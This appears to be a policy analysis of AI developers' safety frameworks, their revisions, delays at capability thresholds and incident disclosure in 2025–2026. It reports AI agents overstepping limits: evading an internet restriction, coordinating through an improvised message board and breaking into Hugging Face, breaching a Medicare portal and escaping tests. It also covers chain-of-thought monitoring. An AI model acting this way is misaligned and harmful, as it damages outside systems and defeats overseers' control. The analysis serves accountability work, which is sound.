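Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several small lapses, including finishing a set of tests three days late. In version 2.0, of October 2024, it extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also dropped a numerical safety margin between current models and dangerous ones, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. Both reasons are plausible, but at the pace AISI has measured, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete more than doubles in six months.

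In March 2025 the company added some thresholds and dropped another promise, which was to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It said that capabilities do not come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This made the policy easier to manage, but the company might then have to set a threshold when a model was already close to it.

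OpenAI revised its framework the next month. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

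AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes the clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure. A reasonable argument for the clause is that a safeguard achieves little if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and a requirement to stay slightly safer than the least careful developer weakens whenever that developer becomes less careful.

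In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stopped requiring the company to protect ASL-3 models from theft by any sophisticated insider. Earlier versions had excluded only sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, not from theft by a few employees.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but the main promise did not depend on what rivals did.

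### Anthropic makes its pledge conditional

On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) replaced that promise with version 3.0, which separated what the company would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic recommended that every developer make a strong argument that its most capable models are safe, but said of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

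Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The company now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model past the threshold for automated research.

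- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

These conditions leave out the case that worries people most, in which a rival is close behind and careless. They may also be hard to satisfy when rivals are careful. If four competitors each had an independent 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four did would be only 41 per cent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and companies keep much of that evidence secret.

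OpenAI and Anthropic place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI must apply its safeguards unless it can show that a rival has released a dangerous system without them. Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. If nobody knows what competitors are doing, OpenAI must still apply its safeguards, but Anthropic need not delay. Anthropic's conditions for delay also never apply to a model whose only dangerous skill is hacking or designing weapons, although the company does promise continuing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

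The new flexibility has one good safeguard against abuse. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those its rivals already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. The trust's approval resembles the second agency's consent in the American bank rules, although the trust is part of Anthropic's own structure.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that the company has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot show that its models are safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays this criticism and a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei pointed to sacrifices the company had made, including its support for SB 53 and its strict filters against biological misuse. These are evidence of good intentions, but an if-then commitment is supposed to help people who cannot rely on a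 company's intentions.

Anthropic's collective-action argument is a strong argument for regulation, as the company itself concludes when it says the best arrangement would have third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate for all the leading developers. The argument is a weaker reason for dropping the pledge before the situation Anthropic feared had arisen. The company could have kept the pledge, added an exception for cases where a rival was careless, and taken on the burden of proving that the exception applied.

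Calvin also criticises a second Anthropic document, a "frontier compliance framework" that he says contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic says in its main policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own risk tiers for hacking and rules for reporting incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to put modest promises in the legal document and ambitious ones elsewhere.

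### Revisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders more influence by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The same month, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to the existing thresholds in its framework, and it still listed that version as its latest in late July. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, dated 8 July, reduced the minimum audience for full Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees, partly to protect sensitive information. Zinner still linked to that version as the current policy on 12 November. Anthropic is considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

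eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI has been preparing a new version of its safety framework since August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In such a run, a model learns by practising tasks and receiving rewards.

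By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Under this system, a model cannot advance until somebody approves it, which is the better default when tests are unreliable. But OpenAI announced the change in a blog post while its new framework was unfinished, and said only that its advisory group "may" review the decisions.

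### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these promises. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper gives quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

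Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. These scores are low, but the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, and the benchmark comes from an earlier paper by one of the researchers. An imaginary company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent, which is a better guide to what is achievable.

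The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary company would have scored 75 per cent and the median score was 20. Most frameworks did not provide for an executive responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The newness of AI is a poor excuse for this, since banks have long had risk officers and auditors.

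Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers, and none reached 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to important steps, including pauses, and often could not tell who had the final say. They also warn that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weakening if a company gives no reasons. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with its reasons, which made it possible to follow the revisions described here.

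The scores measure whether a commitment is written down, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. A reckless company with a well-drafted policy could therefore outscore a cautious one with a vague policy. The scores also involve judgement. They can go out of date quickly, as when Anthropic came first in December and then withdrew its main promise in February.

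## Developers' conduct: what happened when thresholds were reached

A company's conduct can matter more than how strictly its safety framework is worded. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release, although rivals were preparing their own launches and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. After nearly a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

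Amodei called the delay painful, though it was short and the test results favoured the company. Later models were a harder test of the frameworks because they either reached a threshold or came so close that no one could be sure whether they had.

### The episodes from May 2025 to December 2026

The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic. In every case, the company itself decided whether a model had reached a threshold or whether a delay was necessary.

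| When | What happened | Response written beforehand? | What the company did, and for how long | Who outside could check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons | Yes: stronger filters and security | Released it with both; no known delay | Outsiders could attack the filters but not easily inspect the security |
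| July 2025 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology | Yes: safeguards before release | Released it with safeguards; no known delay | British and American government testers |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking | Yes: safeguards before release | Released it; a watchdog group says some safeguards were missing | Anyone who compared OpenAI's documents |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic was worried about releasing Claude Mythos | No threshold for hacking | Held it back for about four months | Anyone could see that it was not on general sale |
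| August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in hacking, weeks after its agents broke into another company | Partly: safeguards during development, or a halt | Paused some Astra work, two weeks of other training, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Nobody had the job |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during tests | No | Paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Nobody had the job |
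| 1 to 3 September 2026 | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in hacking | Yes: safeguards during development and before release | Began releasing it two days later, with limits on hacking | AISI tested it before release and published on 28 September |
| Late September 2026 | An OpenAI agent got round an internet restriction, and GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests | None cited | Paused tool-using work on its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1's October release | Nobody had the job |
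| November 2026 | Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research | Yes: security research, logs, tests and published findings | Accepted those duties; no pause was due | METR, which saw internal data |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic raised its standards for starting a training run | No | Delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks | Evaluators inside the company, within limits |
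| From 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announced a wait before new models help build their successors | No | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Evaluators inside the company, within limits |

These are only the episodes that companies disclosed or journalists uncovered. Anthropic first disclosed its training delay in its share prospectus, where a company can face legal action for misleading investors. If Anthropic had stayed private, it could have kept the delay secret. When a company fails to notice that a threshold was reached, because it ran the wrong test or read the result generously, the failure leaves no trace.

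Selective disclosure could make the record look much better than it is. Suppose companies reached a threshold 20 times, responded well in 8 cases and badly in 12, and disclosed all the good responses but only 2 of the bad ones. The public would see a success rate of 80 per cent when the true rate was 40 per cent. The table is good evidence that a developer can delay a model, but it cannot show how often developers should have delayed a model and didn't.

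### Safeguards that were ready on release day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards in its policy, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. It had not confirmed that the model had done so. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology that July and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking the following February.

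This was sensible, because tests for dangerous abilities are unreliable and applying safeguards to a harmless model has little downside if they are ready. The ratings don't seem to have delayed any of these releases, but that need not count against the companies. An if-then commitment works best when the developer expects to reach the threshold and prepares the safeguards in time to avoid a delay.

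But it matters whether the safeguards met the standard the company had promised. Eight days before the release, Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 standard for protection against theft by insiders. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company met its original standard or lowered it to match the safeguards already in place.

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required a model with High hacking ability to have safeguards against misalignment, for instance against the model deceiving its operators or hiding what it could do. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

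OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were required only if a model had both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, although the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

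OpenAI's reading may be what its staff intended when they wrote the framework. But if a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour after a release, it can choose what its promise meant. Under SB 53, the courts have the final say, but only if the attorney general sues, and the law sets no deadline for that decision.

### GPT-6 Astra and the text of the framework

Astra is the best test of a framework so far, because it received OpenAI's highest rating and the promise attached to that rating was the clearest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a Critical model during development as well as before release, and to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework did not contain that standard, so OpenAI had to write it when a model came close to Critical.

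That happened on the night of 6 August 2026. After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, as it announced the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* lists the controls that followed:

- isolated test environments, with restricted access to networks and tools
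- stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights
- automated monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent, including during training
- a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

The monitors assess the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and can trigger a security response.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Much of its work on Astra and on hacking also remained paused, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it began releasing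 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the company's most capable broadly deployed model.

Releasing a Critical model within two days was not a plain breach of OpenAI's 2025 framework. Unlike the 2023 version, it rates what the model can do separately from its safeguards, and it lets OpenAI release even a Critical model if the company judges that it has reduced the risks enough. OpenAI had also already been working on the safeguards for almost four weeks.

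OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest hacking functions and strengthened the protections in the version for other users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users might have to review an action the safeguards had flagged, while a flagged task running through another company's software would stop. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt harmless work. According to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident*, OpenAI also said it had learned to monitor longer sequences of actions but was still developing the ability to shut agents down automatically.

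The framework gives no figure for how far risks must fall to be reduced "sufficiently", so nobody can say whether these measures achieved that. On 1 September OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders had two days to object, without knowing the deadline. AISI had tested Astra beforehand, but its finding about simulated attacks with the filters off came out 25 days after the release began. The finding shows how much depended on the filters, but not that the release was unsafe.

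OpenAI's decision to let some work on Astra continue after 6 August is harder to reconcile with its promise about development. If the threshold counts as reached once the company cannot rule it out, which is how OpenAI had treated its High ratings, all development should have stopped until the Critical standard existed. OpenAI could answer that it specified new controls the next day, or that the threshold was not reached until its formal ruling on 1 September, when the controls were already in place. Both answers are arguable, but the second would allow a company to avoid ever breaching its promise by delaying its ruling until its safeguards are ready.

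Astra must also have had much of its hacking ability before anyone measured it in early August. Training up to that point had taken place under weaker controls, and a later pause could not change that. Testing the model more often during training would have helped, as would requiring the Critical safeguards to be ready at a lower threshold.

The release was consistent with the framework because the framework left the decision to OpenAI. On 6 September, three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. Two days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI revealed that it already had a more powerful model.

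### Where the delays came from

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pauses to both the evidence about Astra and the incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company later said its changes were not solely a response to the break-in. The written trigger explains the restrictions on Astra fairly well, but a different model broke into Hugging Face, and no threshold in the framework required a general training pause after an incident.

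Incidents and worrying test results also prompted OpenAI's decisions in late September. After an agent got around an internet restriction on 20 September, the company paused tool-using work on its most capable models. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By mid-November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI had fixed the problem in the newer model or found a way to contain it.

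NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic suspended some hacking tests and its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, after models escaped from misconfigured tests. Its longest delay, when it held Mythos back from February to June 2026, did not follow an incident or a written trigger. The model's hacking ability caused the alarm, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking.

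The delay to Anthropic's next model also came from its executives' judgement. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was due to begin in November, but Amodei announced on 30 November that it would not start until January. He said the decision was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. It was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of issues is a good argument for the delay, but it also suggests that Anthropic's earlier models might have been easier to steal.

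A written threshold may have influenced Anthropic's decision to delay training. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This is close to the policy's threshold for automated research, and Anthropic told investors that month that it had met that threshold. But the policy requires a delay at that threshold only under conditions that depend on competitors, and Amodei presented the delay as voluntary.

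Anthropic argued in February that it could not commit to pausing alone, but by November it was delaying alone. This shows that a leading developer can do so for at least six weeks, but not that Anthropic would do so for six months, or if a rival were about to overtake it. An executive can also end a delay that rests on their judgement.

### Can anyone verify a delay?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The company decides when its security is good enough. The post also argues that the delay was not new. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed that a new model's pretraining would be delayed by "more than a month" to protect against theft. The two announcements probably describe the same delay, in which case counting them separately would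 exaggerate the company's restraint.

There are some checks on the claim. A false statement in a prospectus could expose Anthropic to legal action, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that something moved. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, could also compare the announced dates with internal plans. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have given these evaluators less access than the original promise implied. A developer could make its delays much more credible by giving these evaluators its training schedule in advance and letting them report any change.

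The 14-day wait needs the same kind of checking. For two weeks after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use it for research that would make future models more capable, but they may use it for work on alignment, security and safety. Research often serves both purposes. For example, a better way of training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. Anthropic itself decides which research is allowed during the wait.

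The two-week wait would slow progress only a little. If a company trains a new frontier model every 13 weeks, and each one makes research 30 per cent faster than its predecessor did, using the old model for the first two weeks would reduce the company's research output over the period by less than 4 per cent. The wait is more useful for giving staff time to study a model before they rely on it. Two weeks may be enough to notice obvious misbehaviour, but is unlikely to be enough to find a problem that the model is hiding.

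### What a delay costs

Some developers kept releasing models while their rivals held back. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

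Anthropic has a financial reason to avoid delaying a model's release. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of its quarterly revenue. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, and rivals release their next models on schedule, a six-week delay uses up nearly a quarter of that period. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

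Anthropic described this pressure in its prospectus, warning investors that its precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster and that pauses in training could delay revenue. It has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell. But a short delay would not put it in danger of running out of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion, and the share sale in November raised $81 billion.

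Some evidence suggests that the listing affected what Anthropic released. On 19 September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources who said the company was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from Astra. A week earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and two more models followed on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. The delayed training run, by contrast, could not have produced anything to sell before the listing.

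The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic might have released the same models without a listing. It had also paused the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better, which is a more immediate sacrifice than postponing a training run. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, and index funds had to buy them that day. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors liked the delay, though it does suggest that they did not consider it a disaster.

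Outside shareholders could not easily have stopped the delay. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally choose a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The founders' belief that they have to stay near the front may put more pressure on the company than shareholders do. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

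Politicians add to the pressure. Days after Astra's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. If the government believes a delay helps a foreign rival, a developer that keeps its promise may lose political support as well as customers.

### Staff who wanted training to stop

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) relays a report from late November that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. Amodei confirmed in his essay that Anthropic had delayed releases and pretraining, but not how many of its staff held these views.

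"Many" could mean a few dozen people in companies that employ thousands, and worried employees may be more likely than others to talk to journalists. Public statements are firmer evidence. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international arrangement to slow development, and acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe.

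These employees have seen models and test results that no regulator has. None of the frameworks gives their opinion a formal role in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, although at least 200 Anthropic employees see the company's full Risk Reports. A company could hold a secret ballot on that question among employees who have read the evidence, and publish the result alongside its own ruling. The vote need not be binding. If most voters disagreed with the ruling, the board and the public would find out before the model's release rather than from later press reports.

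## Incident reports: who knew, who told whom, and how late

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed one of the company's agents posting on an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to an incident on 5 July did not know the board existed or understand how much the agents' messages mattered. Six days after that incident, OpenAI's agents began to break into Hugging Face.

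Nobody inside or outside the company had the job of collecting such warnings. The table gives the main dates for six sets of incidents, all in 2026 unless marked otherwise. A dash means no date was given.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer found out | Those affected heard | A government heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | – | – | – | 30 July |
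| OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki | Spring | – | – | – | Early September |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | By 24 September |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack itself | – | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Six smaller cases at OpenAI | From October 2025 | At least three on 25 May | – | – | 16 September |
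| An OpenAI agent hacked a New South Wales government system | – | – | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |

Anthropic's three breaches happened during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July that a harmful software package published by one of the models had run on 15 systems. Models from Google and Meta caused incidents in tests run by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for developers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all reported incidents months late.

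### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case is unusually well documented because on 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the US), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

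OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Counting from the American date, OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, 84 in total.

The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. On 15 September the agency confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The responsible minister's advisers heard about it on 17 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email.

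OpenAI could have warned the government first. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact "technical counterparts". He accepted that neither reason was good enough.

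A few days' delay to establish the facts is reasonable, since Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw even with OpenAI's description. But the agency did not need a complete account to start checking, and it took the portal offline the day it confirmed the problem. With a two-line message in August, it could have done so weeks earlier.

OpenAI's leaders may also have had a chance to raise the matter in person. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman about a week before the formal notice. It does not indicate whether Altman knew about the breach.

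Services Australia might have caught the intruder itself in June, but Kwon agreed that it might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A member of the minister's staff asked whether the agency had contacted the AI Safety Institute. Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, replied that it had first focused on verifying and fixing the problem. The staff member suggested informing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

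The government had its own interest in controlling the news. McDonald wrote on 18 September that he would seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so keeping the flaw quiet until it was fixed would have done less to protect users. His team was still checking the logs, though, which may have justified a short wait.

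Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*, reports the Australian government's anger at the company's delay. The government ordered a rapid review, which also covered the government's own arrangements for sharing information and escalating incidents. In November it released the review's 18 recommendations without the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The public therefore cannot read what the review found about the government's own arrangements.

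### Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face case, the victim was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July, three days after it ended. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but OpenAI held the records linking the attack to particular AI agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Axios reports that OpenAI said so publicly the next day and named a second victim, the computing company Modal Labs.

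On 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its report, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own reports explaining what the agents had been doing. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own systems.

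This division of work was quite effective after the attack. The victim told its users quickly, the developer accepted responsibility within about a week of the attack, and people outside OpenAI examined the agents' behaviour in depth. But the response began with the victim noticing the intrusion. The warning signs inside OpenAI began on 12 May, 60 days before the attack, when an agent left the first message for other agents.

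Other cases became public only because outsiders found them. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked the German wiki and that company officials had known but decided not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the hijacking was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* says the company also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of shared software, only after others had made it public.

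OpenAI said it had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* that it was "past time for us to define standards". The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had already signed the EU's code, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. But a disused wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of the code's categories. This gap matters because a model that evades its controls harmlessly may later do real damage.

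### Anthropic's encryption finding

Anthropic acted much faster in November, after an unreleased Claude model found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two American encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. It told several cryptographers privately on 16 November and published the finding on 30 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*.

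On the day of publication, 21 independent cryptographers calling themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group said publicly that, at the sizes used in the two standards, the new attack would need far more computing power than the best existing attacks, which are already impractical. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the group and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards.

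The secrecy did not hold completely. *Nature* speculated about a breakthrough on 26 November, and three days later an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the group's website before the group had published a statement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, describes the alarm that followed and wishes that commentators had waited for the disclosure. Announcing a publication date in advance might have calmed them, but it could also have encouraged attackers to look for the flaw.

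Anthropic had an easier task than OpenAI. Nobody had been harmed, the discovery reflected well on the company, and it is already customary in computer security to warn the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. The case shows that a developer can share a worrying result within two weeks, but it is weak evidence that a developer would do so if the news were embarrassing.

The review group could also become overloaded. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* describes an earlier result that took Claude about a week to develop and two researchers nearly a month to check. If a model produced one such result every week, about nine researchers would have to check them full time. The group's members take part in a personal capacity, and no developer has to consult them next time.

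### Who holds which piece

Each party sees a different part of an incident. The table shows what each is likely to know first and what it usually needs from others.

| Party | Likely to know first | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What its agents did, and the reasoning they wrote out | The full effect on other people's systems |
| Testing contractor | How the test was set up and where it failed | The developer's other tests, and perhaps permission to publish |
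| Victim | Signs of an intrusion, if it is looking | Who or what the intruder was |
| Safety institute | Results of its own tests | Incidents that nobody tells it about |
| Cyber agency | Patterns across many victims | Developers' records |
| Regulator | Whatever the law makes developers report | Cases outside the legal definition |
| Press and outside researchers | Leaks, and traces on the public internet | A right to see the evidence |

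If the same mistake in a test lets one developer's model escape and then another's, a contractor working for both may notice the common fault even if neither developer does. The contractor Irregular was in that position with Google's and Meta's models. But developers pay their contractors and may insist on confidentiality, so a contractor could need a legal right to warn others.

The developer usually has the best overview of incidents. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Each organisation may know only about its own case, while OpenAI has the whole list. With the same list, a cyber agency could look for a common weakness, and a safety institute could study which models caused the incidents.

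### Did each wait for another, or have reasons to keep quiet?

The volunteer's dilemma is one explanation for the delays, but it does not fit the longest silence in the Medicare case. Between 12 August and 10 September, OpenAI had no reason to think anybody else knew about the breach, so it could hardly have expected another organisation to disclose it first.

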